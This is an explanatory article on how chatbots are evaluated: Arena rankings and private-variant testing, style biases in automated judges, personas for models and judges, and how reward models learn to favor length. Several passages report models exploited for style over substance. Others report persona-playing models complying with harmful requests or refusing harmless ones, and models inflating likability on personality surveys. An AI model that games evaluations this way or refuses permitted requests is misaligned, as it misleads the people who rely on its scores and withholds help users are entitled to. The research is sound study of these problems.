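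Companies can also train models on data they collect from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. This suggests that the model had adapted to Arena rather than improved in general, although the experiment doesn't show how much it adapted to voters' taste in style and how much to the kinds of questions they ask.

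Most of the paper's lead researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They want Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

Arena defends private testing in its FAQ. It argues that companies always try many versions before a release, and that testing them on Arena lets the public influence which one they release. Only the released version gets a public score, provided it meets Arena's policy. Arena also has an interest here, since it earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies.

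Arena has changed some of its rules since the dispute. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, restricts the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public, which would exclude a special version like Meta's. Since September 2025 Arena has also labeled a model's score "preliminary" if it first tested the model anonymously, and the label stays until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

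New votes should gradually correct a score that was high by luck, but they won't correct one that is high because the company picked the variant whose style voters liked best, since later voters will probably like that style too. Only style control addresses that advantage, and it covers just the features it measures.

### Does the correction penalize thorough answers?

The main objection to these corrections is that longer answers often say more, so removing the effect of length can also remove credit for useful content.

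Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, and A's answers are always one unit higher on the length feature. The 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.405 in log-odds. With a length coefficient of 0.25, style control reduces the lead to 0.155, which corresponds to a win rate of 54%. The corrected rate is fair if voters were rewarding only the extra words. If they were rewarding extra steps and examples that the question needed, the original 60% was fair, and the correction penalizes A for being thorough. If half of the length effect came from useful content, the fair figure would be 57%.

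The correction can also remove too little of the bias. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, their longest answers will often be their worst, which would make the length coefficient too small.

The AlpacaEval results are some evidence that length and content overlap. GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers scored 41.9% after the correction, compared with 50% for its usual answers, so they may have left out content that mattered to the judge. Mixtral's scores hardly changed after correction, which suggests that its extra words added little. However, the regression may also fit some models better than others.

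Scale AI's correction for loading time raises a similar problem. Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on difficult prompts. The correction lowers their rank because they respond more slowly, even though they use some of that time to work out a better answer.

Researchers also disagree about the role length plays. Li and colleagues call it a confounder, which distorts the comparison and should be removed. Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, meaning that the model affects the length, which in turn affects the verdict. On this view, removing the effect of length changes what the score measures. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long. But chatbot users get answers at their actual length, and may reasonably care whether they are too long or too short.

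### Two rankings, and a way to test them

This is a good reason to publish both rankings. The uncorrected ranking shows which model's answers voters prefer as written, so it suits someone choosing a chatbot to use without customizing its style. The corrected one is more useful to a developer who will specify the length and format anyway. A large gap between a model's two ranks, like Grok-2 mini's fall from sixth to 18th, may mean that its popularity depends heavily on presentation. However, publishing both rankings lets a company advertise whichever rank is higher.

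Neither ranking shows how much of the length effect is bias. The randomized trials that Li and colleagues proposed could help measure it. The plan is still on Arena's site, but no such trial appears in the changelog through October 2026.

Formatting would be fairly easy to test. Arena could remove the headings, bold text and list markers from a random half of a model's answers and compare how often each half wins. Only the layout would change, so any difference would come from it, including any real help it gives the reader. Length would be harder to test. Arena could randomly ask a model for a short or a long answer so that length didn't depend on the question, but the long answers would still contain more material. Raters who know the subject would then have to judge whether the extra material was correct and useful.

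## Are automated judges swayed by style more than people are?

An automated judge is much easier to test for style bias than a person, because researchers can show it hundreds of prepared pairs of answers for a few dollars. In such tests, most judges have favored Markdown more strongly than people do, and most have given correct answers lower scores because they sounded unsure. But judges differ widely from one another, and the most direct comparisons with people included only a few participants.

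### Prompting a judge and testing it

An automated judge is a language model with a grading prompt. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives the user's question and two answers, and returns a verdict of A, B or tie with a reason. In single grading, it receives one answer and returns a score, or just "correct" or "incorrect". Developers can add a rubric, a reference answer, or an instruction to reason step by step before giving the verdict.

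To isolate style, an experimenter needs two answers with the same content. For the Everest question, one answer could put the explanation in bullet points under a heading, with "70 °C" in bold, and the other could give the same facts in a plain paragraph. An unbiased judge should call this a tie. The experimenter also shows the pair in the opposite order, to avoid mistaking a bias toward the first answer for a preference for Markdown.

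Sadman Kabir Soumik, an independent researcher, built 50 such pairs for *Judging the Judges*, ten each in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction-following. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also one of the five judges, wrote both versions. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the Markdown answer minus the share for the prose answer, so it ranges from −1 (always prose) to +1 (always Markdown). If there are no ties, a score of +0.76 means that Markdown won 88% of the time.

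Soumik tested length in the same way, with 50 pairs of answers in which one version added elaboration but no new facts. The original answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. In 16 pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter, so the score is based on actual length.

| Judge | Bias toward Markdown | Bias toward length | Markdown chosen on the 30 pairs people also judged |
|---|---|---|---|
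| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two people | – | – | 57% |

Four of the five judges strongly favored Markdown. The results for length were more mixed, since Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers. In 25 further pairs, Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version really was more complete. Each of the five judges chose the more complete version in 88% to 100% of these pairs.

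Position bias was at most 0.04, but Soumik measured it by showing each judge two identical answers, which are easy to call a tie. Order seems to matter more when the answers differ. To test one of the remedies, Soumik had judges compare 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark with human verdicts, in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. This raised GPT-4o's ties from 14 to 83 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 12 to 54, though some of the added ties could come from random variation between calls.

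### The comparison with people

The human figure of 57% comes from two people, Soumik and one volunteer, who judged 30 pairs. Soumik excluded a third annotator, who chose the first answer every time. The 95% margin of error is about 13 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 70%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is far above that range, but Llama's 73% is only just above it.

The judges could also call ties, which the two annotators never did. Llama called a tie on about a quarter of the pairs and chose Markdown in 96% of the rest. Excluding ties also raises GPT-4o's rate to 57%, the same as the human rate.

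The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Soumik concludes that the judges' preference for Markdown is a bias rather than a response to better readability. But it depended on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose Markdown every time for mathematics, while for creative writing Gemini's bias was only +0.25 and Claude's was zero. Soumik accepts that the judges may prefer Markdown in technical answers because structure improves those answers.

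The scores also can't show how often judges would choose a worse answer because of its formatting. When two answers differ only in style, even a weak preference for one style can decide almost every verdict.

Soumik ran the tests between April and June 2025, and newer versions of the judges may behave differently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three openly available judges on the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient than the old one, while the new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. They didn't measure style bias, but their results are a reason to retest a judge when its version changes.

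### Earlier evidence that style outweighed errors

Researchers have known about these biases since automated judging became popular. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench and found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), this early work also found that judges favored answers in a certain position, longer answers, and their own answers. AlpacaEval's correction was a response to the preference for length.

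People share some of these weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and automated judges.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. They asked four judges for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the models they tested, the style score correlated with the overall score at 0.999 on average, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety.

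That near-perfect correlation doesn't prove that style drove the verdicts. The judge gave all the scores itself, so its style score may simply have followed its overall impression of each answer. Feuer and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing because they changed the answers. They took a well-scoring model and altered all its responses in one way at a time:

| Change to the answers | Drop in the model's score |
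|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The researchers introduced the factual errors by hand. GPT-4o mini made the other changes, with instructions to leave every factual claim intact, and also judged the answers. Heavy compression could still have removed useful explanation, and people might well dislike an obnoxious answer too. But a judge that lowers scores by 13% for an important error and by 96% for sarcasm is a poor guide to accuracy.

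The rankings from such judges also matched tests with known answers only loosely. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of such tests. Human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.68 and 0.65, but eight models are too few to establish the difference. Feuer and colleagues then combined 19 tests into their own benchmark and report that judges' preferences did not correlate with its measures of knowledge, safety or instruction-following.

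### Hedged answers

A hedge is normally part of an answer's substance, but it shouldn't change the verdict when a judge only checks whether the answer matches a known correct one. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently", and people checked that the results read naturally. The judges saw the question, the reference answer and the altered answer.

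These are the shares of correct answers by GPT-4 that each judge accepted:

| Judge | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Hedging hurt answers most when Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o were the judges, while GPT-4 Turbo judged hedged answers slightly more leniently. Being more likely to reject answers that sounded unsure also made some judges appear more accurate on wrong answers. GPT-4o, for example, correctly rejected 88.6% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were hedged and 82.1% when they weren't.

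Nine people did the same task on a sample of 100 questions, with three people grading each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% for unaltered answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. Confident wording can still sway people. Steyvers's participants, who had no answer key, trusted confident explanations more. The automated judges here had an answer key, and hedging still affected the verdicts of most of them.

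Hedging can reverse which model an automated judge prefers. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers only, it won 22.8% of the time. The comparison included cases where both answers were right or both were wrong, so some preference for the unhedged answer could be reasonable. Such a large drop would still discourage a developer from teaching a model to admit uncertainty.

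### Do judges favor their own kind of writing?

In this evidence, automated judges and people differ most over text written by a language model. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models each write descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same models then chose between these descriptions and human-written ones. For products, the models chose the model-written description 26 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. People chose GPT-4's product descriptions 36% of the time, while the five models chose them 77% to 95% of the time.

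*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the results to see whether each model favored its own writing. After adjusting for how much the models as a group liked each writer's text, and how much each model liked model-written text in general, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which is not a clear effect. The models seem to have shared a taste for machine-written prose, so adding judges from other companies would not have removed the bias.

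The order of the descriptions also affected these older models much more than Soumik's figure of 0.04 would suggest. In the runs that recorded which description came first, order alone decided a median of 40% of the choices.

Other evidence does show models preferring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers more favorably than outside judges did. Hiding the writers' names made almost no difference. Shared style could explain this, but the judge may also be favoring the medical opinion it gave. Żatuchin raises this problem about an earlier experiment, in which a model's own text also restated its existing views.

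Two further results suggest that style explains part of the preference. Żatuchin cites work in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges rate selections instead of generated text, which removed most stylistic clues. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. When the selections were labeled, judges raised the scores of those marked as their own and lowered the scores of those marked as another's, regardless of who had made them.

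### What better prompts can fix

Soumik tried eight remedies, and the main results cover four. The first was to swap the order of the answers and record a tie if the verdict changed. Another was a rubric, with which the judge scored answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. A third was step-by-step prompting, which made the judge analyze the answers before choosing, and the fourth combined the other three.

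Soumik measured agreement with people on MT-Bench and on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. The table gives the range of changes across the five judges, in percentage points:

| Remedy | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
| Rubric | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.2 to +7.2 | 0 to +13.0 |
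| All three | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

Step-by-step reasoning was the safest choice, since it never lowered agreement on either benchmark. Most of the gains were small, and Claude had the largest on both benchmarks. The combined method gave the best single result on MT-Bench, reaching 71% agreement when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge.

Ties help explain why swapping worked on MT-Bench but failed on LLMBar. Human raters called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while most of the automated judges called very few, so the ties that swapping added often matched the human verdict. In LLMBar, one answer in each pair is always better, so a tie is always wrong.

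Higher agreement with people did not mean less style bias. The combined method barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for Markdown (+0.76 to +0.74) and increased Claude's (+0.68 to +0.73), even though Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points. It also turned Claude's slight preference for short answers into a slight preference for long ones. Human raters may reward some of the same features, so a judge could match them better without becoming less biased.

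Step-by-step reasoning reduced the Markdown bias more consistently, from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude, but both still strongly preferred Markdown. Step-by-step reasoning also raised GPT-4o's length bias from −0.04 to +0.26, and no remedy reduced length bias in all the judges.

Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Neither was among the eight remedies. Converting the format should work for Markdown because it removes the difference, but removing differences in tone or confidence would require rewriting the answer.

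Changing the prompt did not fully correct the other biases either. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports that some prompts made judges less sensitive to hedges, but none solved the problem. In the medical study, self-preference was no weaker without the rubric, and the researchers doubt that a better rubric would control it.

### When length hardly matters

*Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (Mohanty, Hasan et al., 2026) found almost no relationship between an answer's length and its score. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, graded answers to open-ended chemistry questions from 1 to 7. The judge's prompt included the correct answer and described what each score meant. A 4, for example, meant that an answer had the main idea but lacked key reasoning or detail.

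For answers from three models, the correlations between length and score were 0.03, 0.11 and 0.15, so length accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in scores. GPT-5's answers that scored 5 averaged 255 words, while those that scored 7 averaged 92.

The judge's scores also correlated fairly well with those of human experts. On 250 questions, the rank correlation was between 0.57 and 0.79 on the researchers' own test, depending on which model wrote the answers. It was lower on outside tests, between 0.49 and 0.66, where the judge also rated GPT-4o's answers more than a point higher than the experts did on a five-point scale.

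The difference in tasks probably explains part of the contrast with Soumik's results. The polymer answers differed in correctness, and the judge had a reference to check them against. Soumik's pairs were designed to have equal content, so the judges had little besides style to base a choice on. The same judge could show little style bias on the first task and a strong bias on the second.

The methods also differ. Mohanty and colleagues correlated the length of existing answers with their scores, whereas Soumik varied length deliberately. A correlation across existing answers can hide a judge's preference for length if the long answers include rambling wrong ones, which score low. The same can happen in Arena's regression.

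A reference answer alone doesn't stop style from swaying a judge, since GPT-4o had one when it rejected correct answers for being hedged. The detailed description of each score may have helped in the polymer study, but Mohanty and colleagues didn't test the judge without it. A reference answer also requires somebody who already knows what a good answer contains. Often nobody does when developers use judges' grades as rewards, so style can influence those grades more.

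## Does assigning a persona change how a model is judged?

Telling a chat model that it is an expert rarely makes its answers more accurate, though some personas make them worse. Developers can also change how a model is judged without changing the model itself, by giving the automated judge a persona or telling users that the chatbot has a certain character.

### Personas for the model being tested

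"You are a helpful assistant" is a persona, and developers have often put it at the start of every conversation. In 2023 Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested whether such lines help models answer factual questions, using 162 roles that ranged from relatives to professions. The first version of their paper reported that interpersonal roles consistently improved accuracy. The revised version, with more models and 2,410 questions, found no improvement over a prompt without a role. Picking the best role for each question after seeing the answers did raise accuracy, but much of that gain could be luck, since at least one of 162 attempts at a question will often be right. Methods for choosing the role in advance often did no better than choosing at random.

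The same year, Gupta and colleagues gave four models 19 personas defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics, and tested them on 24 sets of reasoning problems. GPT-3.5 did worse under 80% of the personas, and on some sets its accuracy fell by more than 70%. Sometimes it declined to answer on the grounds that a person of the assigned race didn't know enough mathematics. Yet the models rejected the same stereotypes when the researchers asked about them directly. GPT-4 Turbo was the least affected, but 42% of the personas still lowered its scores.

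Tests on newer models have mostly confirmed that expert personas do little to improve performance. In December 2025 Basil, Shapiro and colleagues tested six models on graduate-level multiple-choice questions. An expert persona that matched the subject made no significant difference to accuracy, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while personas such as a layperson or a toddler generally lowered it. *Principled Personas*, another 2025 paper, tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert personas usually helped or had no significant effect, but that adding irrelevant details to a persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. A developer can therefore use a physician persona to set the tone, but shouldn't rely on it to make answers more accurate.

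### Personas in long conversations

These experiments mostly score the answer to a single question. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tracked personas over more than 100 exchanges. They had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and Michael Scott. The user interviewed the character in half of the conversations and asked for ordinary help in the rest, using requests from real chats, such as one for a shortbread recipe.

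The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from before the first exchange to after the last, and asked the same test questions at each point. As a baseline, they also ran every conversation without a persona.

The models gradually slipped out of character, more so when the user wanted help than when the user asked about the character. Their answers also became more like the baseline's. By the end, software that looks for word patterns distinguishing the two found 41% fewer of them. The conversations all fitted within the models' context windows (the amount of text they can take in at once), so the models could still read the persona instruction. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the instruction's influence.

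At first, the models in character followed general instructions less well than the baseline. In the interviews, they caught up as the character faded. In the help conversations, their scores rose for a while and then fell, and the baseline's scores fell too.

A language model judged the answers to these general instructions, so a model playing a vampire may have lost points for its style even when its answer was sound. IFBench instead uses a program to check exact requirements, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. The models in character also scored below the baseline on IFBench in most rounds, so any bias the judge had against their style can't explain the whole gap.

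Safety also changed over the conversation. At first, the models in character were more likely than the baseline to comply with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. As the conversations went on, they refused more of the harmful requests, but in the interviews they also refused more of the harmless ones. Gemma 3 27B, playing a character called Mary Sibley, initially helped with a question about staging a massacre for a TV show but refused after 102 exchanges.

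Larger models stayed in character better, but even the largest drifted. The experiment used theatrical characters and prewritten user messages, so a model playing an "expert physician" in a real consultation might drift more or less. Still, a test with one question in a fresh chat can overstate how well the persona lasts and understate how well the model will later follow instructions.

### Personas for the judge

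Developers also give personas to automated judges, for example by asking a judge to grade medical answers as a doctor would. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi and Mackenzie, 2026) tested the practice on search results. The judges graded how relevant documents were to a query, and the grades determined the ranking of the search systems that had retrieved the documents.

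The researchers kept a standard grading prompt and added one sentence, "You are acting as [persona]." Some personas matched the query or its subject, and others deliberately didn't. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, the matching personas included a single parent campaigning for education reform and a sociology professor. The mismatched ones included a designer of nightclub interiors. The researchers also used two personas for every query, a fact-checker who favored well-supported documents and a professional search-quality rater.

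The table shows how much the eight personas changed each judge's agreement with human assessors, compared with the standard prompt. The measure is weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The last two columns show how many places a search system moved in the ranking on average.

| Judge | Change in agreement, short factual queries | Change in agreement, longer queries | Places moved, short | Places moved, longer |
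|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.080 to −0.043 | −0.116 to −0.072 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.012 to +0.013 | −0.007 to +0.005 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.051 to +0.037 | −0.015 to +0.008 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.163 to −0.102 | −0.079 to −0.047 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.024 to +0.039 | −0.014 to 0.000 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.193 to +0.023 | −0.173 to −0.008 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

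Most of the judges' grades stayed close to those they gave without a persona. The personas mainly made a judge a little stricter or more lenient, and seldom changed its judgment of a document from relevant to irrelevant. No persona reliably brought the judges' grades closer to people's, and every persona moved the grades of GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model further away.

The largest gain, 0.039 for Qwen 2.5 72B, came from personas the researchers chose because they didn't fit the query. For the school-testing query, the mismatched persona had skills in vendor negotiation and procurement. Relevant expertise can't explain this gain. The same personas also caused the largest loss in the table, for the smaller Qwen model.

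A small change in grades can alter a ranking when the systems have similar scores. On the short queries, the smaller Llama model moved one of 59 systems by 32 places. Its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.90 under the standard prompt, but at only 0.63 when it acted as the fact-checker. The stronger judges mostly preserved the order, though individual systems moved by up to 17 places.

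It is less clear that the personas themselves caused these changes. Mohtadi and Mackenzie didn't add a neutral sentence to the prompt as a control, and any change of wording might move some grades. The search-quality rater persona adds little to a prompt that already asks for relevance grades, yet on the short queries it moved systems by 2.1 places on average, more than five of the other seven personas did.

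Mohtadi and Mackenzie recommend using personas as a stress test rather than as a better way to grade. If a system's rank depends heavily on the judge's assigned role, a developer should have people check it. Their experiment doesn't show whether a persona would protect a judge from style bias, because the judges read short summaries of the documents and the researchers didn't vary their style.

### Combining persona ratings with human ones

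Persona ratings can still be useful when a developer's human ratings come from the wrong people. Suppose a health chatbot's future users are mostly older, but the raters are mostly young crowdworkers who often skip sensitive questions. Their average rating may differ from the users' average. Asking a judge to rate answers "as a 70-year-old woman" is cheap, but the judge may imitate her badly.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine the two kinds of rating. Their method needs human ratings from the available group (the source), descriptions of the intended raters and the answers they would see (the target), and persona ratings for both. It then works as follows:

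1. Train a model on the source data to predict a human rating from the rater's characteristics, the content of the answer and the persona rating.
2. Use it to predict ratings for the target, and take their average.
3. Give each source rating a weight. The weight is larger if that kind of rater and answer is more common in the target than in the source, and larger again if such raters often fail to finish.
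4. Subtract the predicted rating from each actual human rating in the source, multiply the difference by the weight, and add the average result to the average from step 2.

In symbols,

estimate = (1/N_t) Σ μ_i + (1/N_s) Σ α_j (Y_j − μ_j)

where the first sum covers the N_t target cases and the second the N_s source cases. Y is the human rating, μ the predicted rating and α the weight, which is zero if the rater didn't finish.

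Here is an invented example. Older people make up 70% of the users but only 20% of the raters, and the average predicted rating for the users is 4.0 out of 5. Older raters actually gave ratings 0.4 below the predictions, and younger raters 0.1 above. An older rater gets a weight of 70/20, or 3.5, and a younger one 30/80, or 0.375. The correction is then

0.2 × 3.5 × (−0.4) + 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.1 = −0.25

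so the estimate is 3.75. If only half of the older raters had finished, the weight of those who did would double to 7.

The method is "doubly robust" because it still works if one of its two parts is wrong. If the predictions are right on average for every kind of rater and answer, the differences in step 4 average out to zero and the weights don't matter. If the weights are right, the correction removes any error in the predictions. With real data neither part is perfect, and the product of their errors must shrink faster than 1/√N as the sample size N grows. With 10,000 cases, for example, 1/√N is 0.01, which is roughly the product of two errors of about 0.1. Each model's error can therefore shrink fairly slowly. The researchers also split the source data so that no rating was used both to train a model and to correct it.

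To test the method, Guerdan and colleagues deliberately made the source samples unrepresentative and checked how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true average. They used a wholly artificial dataset, real conversations from PRISM with GPT-5's ratings in place of people's, and conversations from DICES that people had rated for harm from 1 to 4.

| Method | Artificial data | PRISM | DICES |
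|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RePPI, an earlier method using both | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust estimator | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The new method did far better than the others, although its intervals on DICES still missed the true average more often than they should. Its performance depended heavily on how the researchers calculated the weights. The version in the table estimates each weight directly. The usual approach separately estimates how common each case is and how likely its rater is to finish, then divides. With text, this can produce very large weights, and on DICES the resulting intervals contained the true average only 32% of the time.

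In most of these tests, the researchers made the persona ratings by adding errors to the human ratings. With real model judges on DICES, the correlation between persona and human ratings ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5. The doubly robust estimator still had much better coverage than RePPI with every judge.

The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same answer alike in both groups. Weighting also can't make up for people missing from the source, for example if it contains no older raters. And the method estimates what the intended users would say, so if they like long answers or miss factual errors, an accurate estimate will include that bias.

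### What users believe about the model

The way a model is introduced to users can also give it a persona. In 2023 Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental-health chatbot, either one based on GPT-3 or a simple rule-based one. They told some participants that the chatbot had caring motives, others that it had manipulative motives, and the rest that it had no motives. The description didn't affect which chatbot a participant got. Participants who perceived the chatbot as caring also found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The effect was stronger with the GPT-3 chatbot.

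Most people who heard the caring or neutral description believed it, compared with 44% of those who heard the manipulative one. The researchers randomly assigned the descriptions but not people's beliefs, so someone might have concluded that the chatbot cared because the conversation was helpful. Expectations could also change the conversation, because a user who expects a caring chatbot may write more warmly and get warmer replies.

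Later studies tested related beliefs but did not exactly repeat this experiment. In 2024 Kloft and colleagues told people that an AI would either improve or worsen their performance on a letter-recognition task, although no AI was involved. Participants expected to do well either way, and the result held in a second experiment. This fits the finding that negative descriptions are harder to believe. In 2025 Rubin and colleagues showed people supportive messages written by AI but labeled as written by either a human or an AI. Across nine experiments with more than 6,000 people, participants rated the messages as more empathetic when they believed a human had written them. This is cleaner evidence that beliefs affect judgment, because the messages didn't depend on what the reader believed.

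Arena reduces this problem by hiding the models' identities during voting. A company that surveys its own customers usually can't hide which model they used, and they may already expect a certain character because of its marketing.

### Measuring personality apart from ability

If a persona can affect both a model's answers and how those answers are judged, it makes sense to measure personality separately. One way is to give the model a questionnaire designed for people. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a framework of this kind, which researchers used to test 18 models and to shape their personalities. But Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) reports that models' answers to personality surveys lean toward traits that make them look likable. Gregory Serapio-García, one of the Cambridge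 researchers, warns in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks. Personality scores can also change during use, as in *Persistent Personas?*, where the characters' measured traits moved toward the baseline's as the conversation grew longer.

Other developers measure traits from a model's answers to ordinary prompts. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) is a free toolkit for this, and its developers cite the wordy, emoji-heavy version of Llama 4 Maverick as a reason for building it. EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, gives models scores from 0 to 10 for traits such as warmth and assertiveness, and an overall Elo rating. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), one language model graded 18 others on reasoning, personality and sycophancy.

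Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, has its own personality test, AA-PersonalityBench, which dates from October 2026. The company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists its tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, but not AA-PersonalityBench, so readers can't learn there who or what assigns the personality scores, or by which rubric.

When language models do the grading, their scores for different traits may not measure those traits separately. A judge that favors an answer may rate it as both warm and intelligent. Similarly, the judges tested by Feuer and colleagues gave nearly matching scores for style and overall quality. Judges from different companies can share the same preferences, so agreement between them wouldn't show that the traits were measured separately. Such scores can show how a particular judge rates one model's manner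 against another's, but it would take further evidence to show that people would notice the same differences or prefer the model with the higher score.

Artificial Analysis could check this by having people rewrite a set of correct and incorrect answers in both a warm and a dry tone, without changing any claims, and sending all the versions to the judge. The warmth score should vary with tone, and the ability score with correctness. People could also rate the warmth of a sample, to show whether the judge's warmth score measures what people consider warmth.

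## How do reward models come to pay for style?

If raters chose the longer answer more than half the time, a reward model can predict their choices better by scoring longer answers higher, even if no rater chose an answer for its length.

Suppose the longer answer won 60% of the pairs in a dataset, and the reward model can't yet distinguish good answers from bad ones. If it gives every answer the same score, its average training penalty is 0.693. If it scores each longer answer 0.405 points above its rival, the penalty falls to 0.673. This improvement is small but easy to find, because length is visible in every answer, whereas recognizing a wrong boiling point takes knowledge of physics.

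### Length in preference data

Chosen and rejected answers often differ only slightly in length. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The chosen answers also expressed joy and love a little more often, and anger a little less often.

*PIKA* (2025) reports a larger difference for 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The chosen answers were 7.5% longer on average, and the longest candidate was chosen for 30.8% of the prompts, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. A reward model chose the answers, so these figures describe a preference it had already learned. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the dominant factor.

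A difference in length need not be a bias either. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long pieces of writing, short answers were more common among the rejected ones, but the paper points out that detail matters in such tasks. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer, and that preference was associated with worse scores on the criteria most important for safety.

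### How a slight imbalance becomes a strong preference

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced length from the preference data to the trained chat model. They used three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to open-ended questions, and Stack contains technical questions whose answers are ranked by upvotes. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair and was prompted to make one of them worse. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, then used it to train a small Llama model with RLHF.

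| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before → after RLHF (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations are calculated across eight answers to the same prompt, so they can't be explained by some questions needing longer answers. They are surprisingly high. On WebGPT, length accounted for about half of the variation in the reward model's scores, even though always picking the longer answer would have been right only 55.7% of the time.

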